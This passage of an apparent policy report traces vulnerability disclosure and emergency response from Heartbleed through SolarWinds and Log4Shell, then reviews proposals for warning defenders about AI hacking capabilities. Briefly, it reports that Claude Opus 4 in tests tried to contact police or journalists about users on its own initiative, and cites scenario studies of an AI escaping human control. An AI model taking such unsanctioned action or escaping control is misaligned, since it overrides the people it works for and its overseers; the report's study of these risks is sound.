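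The Canada Revenue Agency closed its online services on 8 April, during tax season, after learning that they were vulnerable. An intruder still took about 900 people's social insurance numbers over six hours, according to CTV News' *CRA says 900 social insurance numbers taken in Heartbleed exploit*. On 10 April the government ordered all federal departments to disable vulnerable public websites until they had installed and tested the patch. The tax agency reopened its services that Sunday and extended the filing deadline to 5 May. The intruder, a computer science student, later received an 18-month conditional sentence, IT World Canada reported.

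The most serious case, and the least certain, was the breach of Community Health Systems, a large US hospital group. On 10 April attackers entered its network through its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in from outside. The company estimated in its *Form 8-K* (2014) that they had copied the personal data of 4.5 million people. HHS's *Resolution Agreement*, a later settlement with the US health department, gives the figure as 6,121,158.

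Neither document mentions Heartbleed. The claim that attackers used it against CHS comes from Kennedy (2014), in *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability*, which relied on an anonymous source close to the investigation. Kennedy, who ran a security company, wrote that the attackers had used the flaw to read login details from the memory of a Juniper device. He told Reuters that several sources had confirmed this, according to Finkle and Kurane (2014).

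Attackers did use this method. Glyer and DiGiamo (2014), of the security company Mandiant, described an attack on an unnamed organisation's VPN, and Help Net Security dated that attack to 8 April. This makes the account of the hospital breach plausible, but it remains unconfirmed. If the account is right, it mattered that Juniper had received no early warning, because the hospital group had to wait for Juniper's patch.

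Earlier warning would not have solved everything, though. The FBI told the company about the intrusion on 18 April, but investigators found signs of the attackers until August. In its settlement with the company, the health department alleged that the company had failed to respond properly for two months after the FBI's call.

### When a government already knows

The week Heartbleed was made public, Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about it for at least two years, which the NSA denied. The stored traffic gives the denial only modest support, since it came from a few networks and would not show a careful attack elsewhere.

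The report drew attention to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, policing or military use. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described the process in a blog post on 28 April 2014. He wrote that officials had no hard rules, but they asked how widely critical infrastructure used the software, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, and how likely someone else was to find it. They weighed the answers against how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. They could also use a flaw for a short time and then disclose it.

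The White House published a fuller charter in November 2017. Under it, an agency submitted a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which circulated it to other agencies with an interest. If they disagreed about disclosure, an interagency board decided. The Treasury and the Department of Energy had seats on the board, so departments that deal with banks and power companies could argue for disclosure. The health department had no permanent seat, though other agencies could join when they had a stake. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies could also restrict what the government disclosed.

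Heartbleed shows why the likelihood of rediscovery matters so much in these decisions. Two teams found a two-year-old flaw within weeks of each other, and an agency that had kept it secret could not have known that they were about to. But the process covers only flaws that the government holds, and it mainly determines whether the maker is told about them, so it would not have put a bank or a hospital on Google's list.

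### A small group or a wide one

The security analyst Patrick Gray thought Google had handled the disclosure well. He said it was reasonable for the company to repair its own servers first, and that 11 more days made little difference after two years. He would have told only people he trusted personally, because groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". Telling a company like CloudFlare early also protects many websites with one repair.

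Willy Susilo, a computer science professor, called Google selfish for telling its friends about the bug before it told OpenSSL. An unnamed member of a large Linux distribution wanted vendors to get at least three days' notice, and ideally seven. Eronen thought OpenSSL should have kept the bug secret even after the second report, so that more websites could patch before publication, though he accepted the greater risk of a leak. The Federal Trade Commission said that week that antitrust rules did not prevent companies from sharing threat information, according to The Verge Today's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*.

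A rough model shows how the size of the group and the length of the embargo interact. Suppose that each of $n$ recipients has a probability $p$ of leaking the secret on any day, and that outsiders have a probability $r$ of finding the flaw themselves. The chance that the embargo lasts $d$ days is then

$$(1-p)^{nd}\,(1-r)^{d}$$

With invented values of 0.1 percent for $p$ and 2 percent for $r$, a secret shared with 10 recipients has a 60 percent chance of lasting 17 days, the time from Google's patch to publication. With 100 recipients, the chance drops to 13 percent. If those 100 need to keep it for only three days, the chance is 70 percent. Real leaks are not this regular, and a larger group will probably include less careful people. Even so, these results are a reason to keep the group small while the maker writes the patch, then widen it for a few days before publication.

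OpenSSL did roughly that with its next serious flaw, in June 2014. According to a timeline posted by Solar Designer, the project first tested its fix with two infrastructure providers, then offered details to operating-system distributors from 2 June, three days before publication. Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, each found a problem with the patches on the first day. If OpenSSL had told nobody, it would have shipped those mistakes to everyone. But the process took five weeks from the first contact, which gave outsiders plenty of time to find the flaw.

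In Heartbleed's case, the evidence supports telling a wider group in advance and keeping the embargo short. The embargo ended because someone else found the bug independently, which keeping the group small could not have prevented. More notice would have let Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper prepare patches for the first day, when attackers were already starting to scan. It would have helped much less with operators who still hadn't installed a patch two months later.

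OpenSSL published its first security policy in September 2014, and a member of the team told Threatpost that Heartbleed had been the wake-up call. Deciding who should get advance notice of vulnerabilities remained awkward. *Early access to security issues for support customers* (2018) discussed the problems of selling advance notice, including the work of vetting buyers. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) then allowed advance notice for premium support customers, who could help test fixes, but kept the private period to about a week. Anthropic had to make a similar choice in April 2026, when it selected partners for Mythos Preview.

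Under OpenSSL's current *Security Policy*, selected organisations usually get details and patches two weeks before a release that fixes a serious flaw. They include operating-system makers and some commercial customers, and OpenSSL can remove any that leak the information. Everyone else can subscribe to a public list that usually gives the release date and severity a week ahead, but no technical details. A hospital is unlikely to qualify for the first group, but it can use the public notice to have staff ready on release day.

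## 2020 to 2021: SolarWinds, Log4Shell and emergency orders

After Heartbleed, an operator could protect itself by installing the maker's update and replacing its keys, but in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, the intruders got in through the maker's update. Log4Shell, which followed a year later, was a flaw in a free component used in so many programs that many organisations didn't know they had it. CISA issued an emergency directive in each case. It ordered agencies to switch off a single SolarWinds product by the next day, while for Log4Shell it ordered them to look for a component that could be in almost any of their software.

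### How a genuine update let the intruders in

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors and manages the machines on a network. Orion stores login details for many of those machines, so anyone who controls it can reach much of the network.

Intruders had broken into SolarWinds itself as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They first added test code to Orion to check that they could change the software. On 20 February 2020 they added Sunburst, a backdoor (a hidden program that gives an outsider access). They inserted it during the build, the step that turns programmers' source code into software that customers can install, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on the SolarWinds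 Cyber Espionage Attack* (2021). SolarWinds then signed and shipped the result, so a customer who checked the digital signature would have found it valid.

Customers could download the tampered updates from late March to early June 2020. To avoid detection, Sunburst did nothing for about two weeks after installation. It then collected information about the network and sent it to the intruders, who used it to choose their victims. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the intruders broke into fewer than 100 of them. An official at the White House's National Security Council said nine federal agencies were among the victims.

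SolarWinds released clean versions of Orion on 14 and 15 December, but these fixed only Orion itself. In the networks they had chosen, the intruders had already installed other malicious programs and obtained legitimate login details, so they could get back in without Orion. They also abused SAML tokens, digital passes that one service accepts as proof that another has already checked a user's identity. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes investigations of similar token abuse at organisations where nobody had found affected Orion software. An organisation could therefore still have the intruders in its network even if it had removed Orion or had never used it.

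### An order on Sunday evening, due at noon on Monday

The first public sign came on 8 December, when the cybersecurity company FireEye, one of the victims, announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye told SolarWinds about Sunburst on 12 December, and SolarWinds warned its customers the next day, a Sunday. Reuters reported the same day that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and an agency of the Commerce Department. CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 that evening, according to SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*.

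Such an order requires a known or reasonably suspected threat that is "substantial", as CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* explains. The law sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to make that judgement at the time. To protect a system, the directive can require an agency head to take "any lawful action" in operating it. It covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not military, intelligence or other national security systems. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* counted Emergency Directive 21-01 as the agency's fifth under powers that Congress had granted in 2015.

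Agencies had to disconnect or power down the listed versions of Orion immediately, and their chief information officers had to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. Agencies with the expertise had to copy the machines' memory first, because switching off a computer destroys evidence investigators may need. The directive also barred agencies from installing the coming SolarWinds patches until CISA gave further instructions. They had to assume that the intruders had compromised every machine Orion monitored, rebuild those machines from trusted copies and reset the passwords.

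The first order covered more versions of Orion than necessary. CISA shortened the list on 18 December, and on 6 January it divided networks by how far the intruders had got. If an investigation showed that Sunburst had only contacted its server, an agency could rebuild Orion and use it again after updating CISA. If there were signs of further activity, the affected machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. Starting too broadly seems reasonable. An agency without Orion could see less of its own network, but it could restore the program later, whereas waiting for an accurate list would have given the intruders five more days.

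The directive was only advice outside the federal government. The Association of State Drinking Water Administrators' notice *CISA issues Emergency Directive in Response to SolarWinds Hack* (2020) told the water sector that the directive's steps deserved its "close attention".

### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

On 16 December the government announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for managing a significant cyber incident. The FBI led the investigation of the attackers and helped identify victims. CISA led the work of protecting systems and was the contact for companies and foreign governments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence led on intelligence, and the NSA supported the others with intelligence and technical advice. The National Security Council met with them weekly. The group had no extra powers of its own and coordinated what its members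 did under their existing authority. Only CISA's directives could compel an agency to disconnect Orion, and the group could not compel power companies to do so.

Officials from three of the four agencies told GAO that the regular meetings had improved coordination, though they were judging their own work. They also said that law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies could not all see the same information because some of it was classified, and that their only shared channel was email.

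In March 2021 a second group formed after attackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. This time about ten companies joined as formal partners. They could tell the government what it could not easily see for itself, including how many servers still needed patches and where attacks were happening. All 23 large civilian agencies that reported to CISA patched or disconnected their affected servers. As with SolarWinds, though, patching did not always remove the attackers, who could leave behind small programs that let them return after an update.

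The agencies' reports on SolarWinds show how hard it was to be sure that the intruders had gone. Fourteen of the 23 agencies reported no unusual activity and five reported some. But six of the 23 did not have enough records to tell what had happened, so a report of no unusual activity was sometimes weak evidence. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Even 180 days of logs would have reached back only to mid-June, after the intruders had stopped adding Sunburst to the updates.

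Both coordination groups dissolved by 19 April 2021, before the SolarWinds repairs were complete. On 14 May, five months after its first order, CISA (2021) published detailed steps for evicting the intruders. Agencies with evidence of further activity had until 16 July, or 90 days after discovering it, to complete them. In August, four agencies said they had completed the steps or planned to, with some deviations. Agencies could disconnect Orion overnight, but removing the intruders took more than half a year. GAO warned that the intruders might still have undetected access.

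### What banks and power companies did

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, told them on 18 December to report whether they had used the tampered software. It later interviewed 88 companies that had vulnerable versions of Orion. Thirty-six had Sunburst, and the other 52 had only Supernova, a separate weakness that SolarWinds announced on 24 December.

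Of the 36 companies with Sunburst, 34 disconnected or patched Orion within three days and the rest within six, so most had finished before the regulator's alert went out. Companies told the department that they had relied on its guidance and on guidance from SolarWinds, FireEye and CISA. The rush also led 47 of the 52 companies with only Supernova to fix that problem by 20 December, before anyone had announced it.

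The companies reported these figures themselves, and none had found signs that the intruders had gone beyond the backdoor. The figures still suggest that financial companies can act within days when they know which product to look for and can switch it off without stopping payments. One company patched quickly, on 15 December, but chose an older version that was still vulnerable and didn't install the right one until the 19th.

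The New York State Department of Financial Services also found poor updating habits, despite the good response. All 36 companies with Sunburst had skipped updates in August and October that would have removed it. Sixteen of the other 52 hadn't updated Orion since 2019 or earlier, which kept Sunburst out but left them with other known flaws.

The electricity sector took longer to find out how exposed it was. NERC had been a voluntary body when it surveyed utilities before 2000, but it was now a regulatory authority backed by the US and Canadian governments. On 14 December, utilities and federal officials discussed the attack. On 22 December, NERC issued an alert asking utilities to report by 5 January whether they had Orion on their office networks or in their operational technology, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor*. The sector's information-sharing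 centre, the E-ISAC, started emergency broadcasts to its members and helped lead teams supporting the response, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024).

About a quarter of roughly 1,500 utilities had installed the tampered SolarWinds software. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reported that a minority of those had it in operational technology networks. NERC said the utilities had reported no significant further activity by the intruders, and one of its executives credited clear communication from the government with reducing the utilities' exposure.

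Outside experts were more cautious. David Doggett of Red Balloon Security told Utility Dive that it was too early to conclude that nothing had followed, because the intruders could have left backdoors in network equipment and control devices. GAO's findings on missing logs give his caution some support, since large federal agencies couldn't always reconstruct what had happened and many small utilities probably couldn't either. The sector may have escaped harm more because the intruders mainly wanted government secrets than because of anything it did.

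### Log4Shell: a repair that may have revealed the flaw

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let text in a log make Log4j look something up on another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login box, for example. If the program recorded it, Log4j could contact the attacker's computer, download code and run it. The attacker needed no password, and the victim did not have to click on anything. US analysts gave the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

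The main public account is *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, emails Apache about the flaw, with a working demonstration |
| 29 November | Apache's developers begin reviewing repairs on a public website |
| 1–2 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing the engineer's demonstration |
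| 6 December | Apache posts a trial version of the repaired software |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts about the flaw on the social network WeChat |
| 10 December | Apache releases the repaired version, and CISA urges everyone to update |
| 14–28 December | Researchers report more flaws, and Apache releases three further versions |
| 17 December | CISA issues Emergency Directive 22-02 |

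Apache had decided an embargo was impractical because Log4j was in so many products. It didn't publish a warning, but anyone watching could see its developers discuss the repair. The WeChat post analysed the trial version, so the board thought BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, might have discovered the flaw by examining that version. The board couldn't confirm this, and BoundaryX didn't reply to its questions. If the board's suspicion is right, the repair revealed the flaw before most users could install it. OpenSSL had tested its June 2014 patches in private, which took weeks but avoided that risk.

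Operators got no lead time. One technology company saw a surge of scanning less than two hours after publication. Five days later, Cloudflare, a website protection company, saw 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Some came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders often couldn't tell them from criminals. Akamai estimated that known malicious actors accounted for about 57 percent of the activity it saw in the first week.

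Many security staff first heard about Log4Shell on Twitter, where people were also posting advice on how to block it. CISA set up Slack channels that gave the government and companies the shared, immediate contact officials had lacked during SolarWinds. Members of its new industry partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, sent it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. CISA could also use some material that members never published.

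Emergency Directive 22-02 gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. By then they also had newer versions of Log4j to install, because the first fix had not solved the problem. An organisation that had worked through a weekend to install the 10 December version had to update again the following week. The board found that the repeated updates caused confusion and "patching fatigue".

### Why operators couldn't find it

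Unlike SolarWinds, which knew who its customers were, Apache had no list of Log4j's users, because anyone can download Log4j and build it into other software. It can be buried several layers deep, inside a component of another component. A hospital that buys the finished program can't tell that Log4j is inside, and the company that sold it may not know either. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* puts the number of affected Java packages at more than 35,000, over 8 percent of those in the main public collection. Searching for a file called Log4j doesn't always find it, because developers often pack components inside other files.

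A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a computer-searchable list of a program's components and their versions. If a hospital had one for every program it used, it could search them for Log4j and find out within minutes which programs to ask about. Without them, it has to scan each machine or wait for each supplier to investigate. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, made a similar point about SolarWinds in Cybersecurity Dive. The publication reported that a joint paper on the attack by NERC and the federal energy regulator had not recommended SBOMs. Some industrial companies may not have known they were running Orion.

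An SBOM would shorten the search but not the rest of the repair. It shows that a program contains Log4j but not whether an attacker can reach it, and the hospital still has to wait for the supplier's patch. It also doesn't help with any program missing from the hospital's own inventory. It would not have revealed Sunburst either, because the intruders added that to Orion without SolarWinds' knowledge. The board recommended better tools for making and using SBOMs, and suggested that the government explore a basic transparency requirement for companies that sell it software. That caution was probably right in 2022, when too few suppliers could produce lists that their customers could use.

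### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, partly because of SolarWinds, President Biden ordered that a Cyber Safety Review Board be set up and that it review that attack first. The board still didn't exist in December. When it first met, in February 2022, it was assigned to review the Log4j vulnerability instead. The National Security Council had done its own review of SolarWinds but restricted its circulation, so GAO could describe it only in outline.

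The board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, roughly a year's work for 16 people. This delayed other urgent work, including repairs to other vulnerabilities. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act, but there were few of them.

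By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had expected. Ransomware criminals and hackers working for several governments had still used it. The board admitted that nobody had reliable figures, because many organisations didn't record such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary. It also hadn't managed to reach the makers of medical devices, so its findings are weak evidence about hospitals. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

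Two of its recommendations addressed the limits of CISA's power. One was for federal and state regulators to use their own authority to implement CISA's guidance, which could make that guidance mandatory for a bank or a utility. The other was for CISA to speed up new rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report incidents, as Federal News Network noted.

The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) reported that its first review had depended on CISA's existing staff and voluntary witnesses, and it asked for the authority and resources to become permanent. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The department could do this without asking Congress because the board existed under a presidential order.

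### China's reporting rule

Alibaba's engineer followed the usual practice of telling the software's maker first, which may have got the company into trouble in China. Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. That December, Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing threat information for six months because it had not reported Log4Shell promptly.

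China's government told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba had notified the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer's email to Apache and four days after the flaw became public. The government didn't answer the board's question about a sanction, and the board could find no official explanation. It's unclear whether the two-day rule applied, because Alibaba had found the flaw in someone else's software, though its own products may have contained Log4j.

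One of the board's two concerns was that the rule could give the Chinese state access to serious flaws before anyone had repaired them. If Alibaba had reported Log4Shell within two days, the ministry would have known about it 13 days before the public. The board found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before publication. The American process for deciding whether to disclose flaws carries a similar risk, but it deals with flaws the government already holds, while the Chinese rule requires companies to report the flaws they find.

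The other concern was that researchers would stop warning foreign software makers if they saw a company punished for doing so. Apache learned of Log4Shell because a Chinese engineer chose to email it. A rule that discouraged such warnings would leave software makers and their users less time to respond.

### An intrusion and a published flaw as triggers

CISA had no preset trigger for acting in either emergency. In both, it decided to act after private companies had found the problem, and what it could usefully order depended on the kind of problem they had found.

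Evidence of the SolarWinds intrusion did not emerge until more than eight months after the first tampered update, but it was specific. CISA knew the product, most of what it needed to know about the affected versions, and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, so within hours it could write an order that an agency could carry out overnight. The number of actual victims was also small enough for investigators to work with them individually.

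Log4Shell was published before the mass attacks began, so an operator that moved fast had some chance of protecting its systems first. But every organisation was a possible target, and attackers could start at once while defenders were still searching for vulnerable systems. CISA gave public advice within a day and took another week to issue a binding order. A faster order would have helped most with systems that agencies already knew were exposed. A next-day deadline would also have required agencies to fix systems they couldn't yet find.

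The government response could, in principle, have started earlier, because Alibaba told Apache about the flaw 15 days before it became public. If Apache had told CISA then, agencies could have started looking for Log4j before attackers did. The reason for the search would have been hard to keep secret, though, because thousands of people would have had to take part.

An AI developer that discovers a capability jump during testing can warn governments before any attack or publication. That warning would come earlier than the events that triggered CISA's emergency orders, but it would be less specific. On 13 December 2020 CISA could name the program that agencies had to disconnect. It couldn't yet do so if it knew only that a new model can find thousands of flaws. Even the shorter repair deadlines in CISA's 2026 directives can apply only to identified flaws.

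## 2023 to March 2026: proposals for warning defenders before a model is released

By 2024, researchers had described in some detail how an AI developer could warn defenders about a dangerous capability before releasing the model, an idea they borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The US government adopted only parts of their proposals. In March 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no federal rule required a developer to tell anyone that its model had become much better at hacking.

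### Treating a capability like a flaw

In June 2024, a group of AI policy researchers proposed Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC). A dual-use capability is one that people can use for serious harm as well as for good, such as finding software flaws. The researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. CDDC keeps the basic order of vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder tells a coordinator and the coordinator tells whoever can act, but this process is harder to carry out for a capability than for a software flaw.

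| | Software flaw | Model capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the finder reports | A defect in a particular product | Something a model can do |
| Who can act | The product's maker, then its users | Agencies, AI companies and the owners of exposed systems |
| What removes the danger | A patch, once users install it | No single repair |
| How attackers get it | By finding the flaw or hearing about it | By using, stealing or building a model that has it |

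The finder is usually the developer, which tests its own models, but it could also be an outside evaluator such as METR, a government testing team, or an independent researcher who notices something after release. Employees could go to the government directly, and the researchers wanted the law to protect employees who did.

The coordinator would be a clearinghouse, an office that receives reports, ranks them and forwards the serious ones. The researchers wanted Congress to create it inside the government. It could be part of CISA or of the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department that companies might trust more because the department doesn't regulate them. The researchers estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

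Each type of danger would have a standing working group of agencies, companies and outside experts, so the coordinator could brief all of them at once. CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks, joined by offices of the Energy and Treasury departments. The proposal's tentative list of members for that group did not include the health department. The most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

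Defenders are anyone who can reduce the harm. Agencies can warn the sectors they work with, AI companies can restrict a model or check their own models for the same capability, and cloud providers can refuse to run the model.

A report would identify the developer and the model. It would give the results of every test for dangerous capabilities, the computing power used in training, and the developer's current and planned safeguards. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because a spy or a competitor could use them to build a similar model.

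The researchers wanted legal deadlines for reporting but did not say how long they should be. They pointed to two existing rules for cyber incidents, which give infrastructure companies 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour. They also wanted the working groups to track small improvements between reports. Several of the experts had warned that a system that responded only to sudden jumps would miss a danger that built up gradually.

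### One report, step by step

The researchers illustrated the process with a hypothetical case in which a developer's tests, partway through training, show that its new model is far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA as leader of the cyber group. CISA checks the test results, finds them alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security to prevent theft of the model and limits what users will be able to do with it.

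The federal departments responsible for each sector then begin the slower work of using the model, with the developer's help, to look for flaws in that sector's systems, and the flaws are patched. A year after the repairs, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities and uses it to attack American infrastructure, with little effect.

This ending is optimistic. The case covers patching in a few words, although repairs took months after both Heartbleed and SolarWinds. CDDC was also designed for at most 1,000 capability reports a year, but a single capability can turn up tens of thousands of possible flaws, as Anthropic's models did in 2026. CDDC deals well with who should be warned but offers much less on who will do the repairs.

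### The adaptation buffer

The hypothetical case also assumes that defenders have plenty of time before attackers catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for this period, which runs from a capability's first appearance in a leading model to its wide availability.

Toner expects every buffer to end, because once one developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. To stop a given capability from ever spreading, a government would have to monitor ever smaller developers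 ever more closely. Toner thinks this would fail and threaten people's freedom, so she would rather delay the spread and use the time to prepare.

The buffer is usually longer than the lead time defenders actually get:

$$\text{lead time} = \text{buffer} - \text{delay before the warning} - \text{attackers' head start}$$

The head start is the time between the first attackers getting the capability and its becoming widely available. If, for example, the buffer is 12 months, the developer and the government take 2 months to warn operators, and a well-funded state steals the model 4 months before others can use a similar one, operators have 6 months to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also treats as decisive the time between a company telling governments about a capability and the capability spreading to malicious actors. It adds that the American and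 British AI safety institutes had no way to track models that companies used only for their own research. A company could therefore use up part of the buffer before any government knew it had started.

According to Toner, developers can provide more time by delaying wide release, and forecasters can do so by getting better at predicting specific capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. She suggested using the time to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools on the best models and plan how to recover from a major attack, though she said she was not a cybersecurity expert. She also said the plan could fail if AI advanced very fast, or if somebody found a technique that suddenly made widely available models much better at hacking. Toner had in mind gaps of months or years, but GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks.

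### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues classified what society can do with the time a warning provides. They described harm from AI in five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Companies and governments can act on the first two steps by changing or restricting the model. Adaptation means acting on the last three, which reduces the damage even if the capability spreads.

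Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues gave international justice agreements and better detection of intrusions as examples of avoidance. Their examples of defence were AI-assisted security and information-sharing networks, and their examples of remedy were spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation. They did not compare the value of these measures.

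The distinction helps most when a warning describes a capability but no specific flaw. A hospital then has no patch to install, but it can immediately test its backups and rehearse working on paper. Both will limit the damage whichever flaw an attacker uses.

Someone still has to decide when to start such plans. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this by writing scenarios for three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they described a plausible course of events, asked how the federal government would detect it and what it could do, and looked for gaps. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried enough to warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

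Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies. They also recommended response plans with triggers set in advance, and regular drills to test them. They claimed only that their scenarios were plausible. Such scenarios can reveal that a plan is missing, but not how likely the emergency is.

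The federal plan for major cyber incidents dated from 2016. Officials published a draft revision in late 2024 but had not finished it by November 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation.

### The coordination gap

Leading AI companies had their own safety policies, which listed test results that would oblige them to add safeguards or hold back a model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies neglect what happens outside the company when prevention fails. If a serious capability gets out, a cloud provider, a bank and a government agency may each have to improvise without knowing what the others intend to do.

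His explanation is that a company that delays a release or pays for standby staff bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread over everyone who avoids an attack, including its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. A published plan also limits a company's freedom to change course under competitive pressure. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview shows that a company will sometimes accept such costs, but it did not oblige any competitor to do the same.

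Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players together had to contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Players in an experiment differ greatly from AI companies, so this is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

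He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans.

Suppose a hospital group plans to wait for its software supplier's patch, and the supplier plans to help its largest customers first. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but anyone who reads both can see that the hospitals will be unprotected for the first few weeks and need a temporary measure.

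Governments could reward good plans with access to public contracts or lighter regulation, and could require a bond that an organisation would lose if it didn't act as promised. Mengesha doesn't think a global agreement is realistic, so he would start with willing organisations in one country or sector, a set of scenarios, a reviewer and regular exercises. He concedes that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel safer than they are. The Year 2000 surveys had a similar weakness, because companies reported on their own readiness. Exercises would expose some of the plans that organisations can't or won't carry out.

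### False alarms, leaks and unwilling companies

A false warning costs operators money and makes them less likely to act on the next one. Mengesha accepts this and adds that false alarms create pressure to relax the rules. The CDDC researchers proposed that government experts check reports and match the response to the danger. They suggested adapting a method CISA uses to rank software flaws, with decisions ranging from "track" to "act". A bank would then not need to disconnect anything over a report that officials were only tracking. However, time spent checking a report reduces the lead time defenders have.

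Leaks are less of a problem for capability reports than for reports of flaws. The CDDC researchers reasoned that defenders still have time as long as attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. Someone who learns the details of a flaw may be able to use it the same day, but someone who learns that an unreleased model can find flaws still needs the model. The leak could still tell thieves which company to target. Once defenders use the model to find actual flaws, they face the same risks as in any embargo.

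The objection that companies may not report at all is harder to answer. Egan and colleagues describe how openness can hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists in tests where prompts encouraged it to take initiative. The company drew criticism, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

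Egan and colleagues recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and a ready-made plan for compulsory reporting in case voluntary sharing broke down. Members of Congress introduced a whistleblower bill in May 2025, but it had not advanced by November. Mengesha argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This is reasonable for companies that want to cooperate, but a company that wants to hide a capability is the least likely to report it voluntarily.

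A reporting duty needs a threshold, and many of the experts the CDDC researchers interviewed independently said that existing definitions were too vague. Companies might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. The researchers wanted NIST to lead work on categories based on factors such as likely harm and ease of misuse. They recognized that verbal ratings would still be ambiguous, since one official might take "high" to mean 10 deaths and another 1,000. They did not propose a threshold themselves, and the US government returned to the problem in 2026 with Executive Order 14409.

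### What existed by March 2026

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, briefly required developers of the most powerful models to report regularly to the Commerce Department, including on some of their test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or $10^{23}$ for those trained mainly on biological data.

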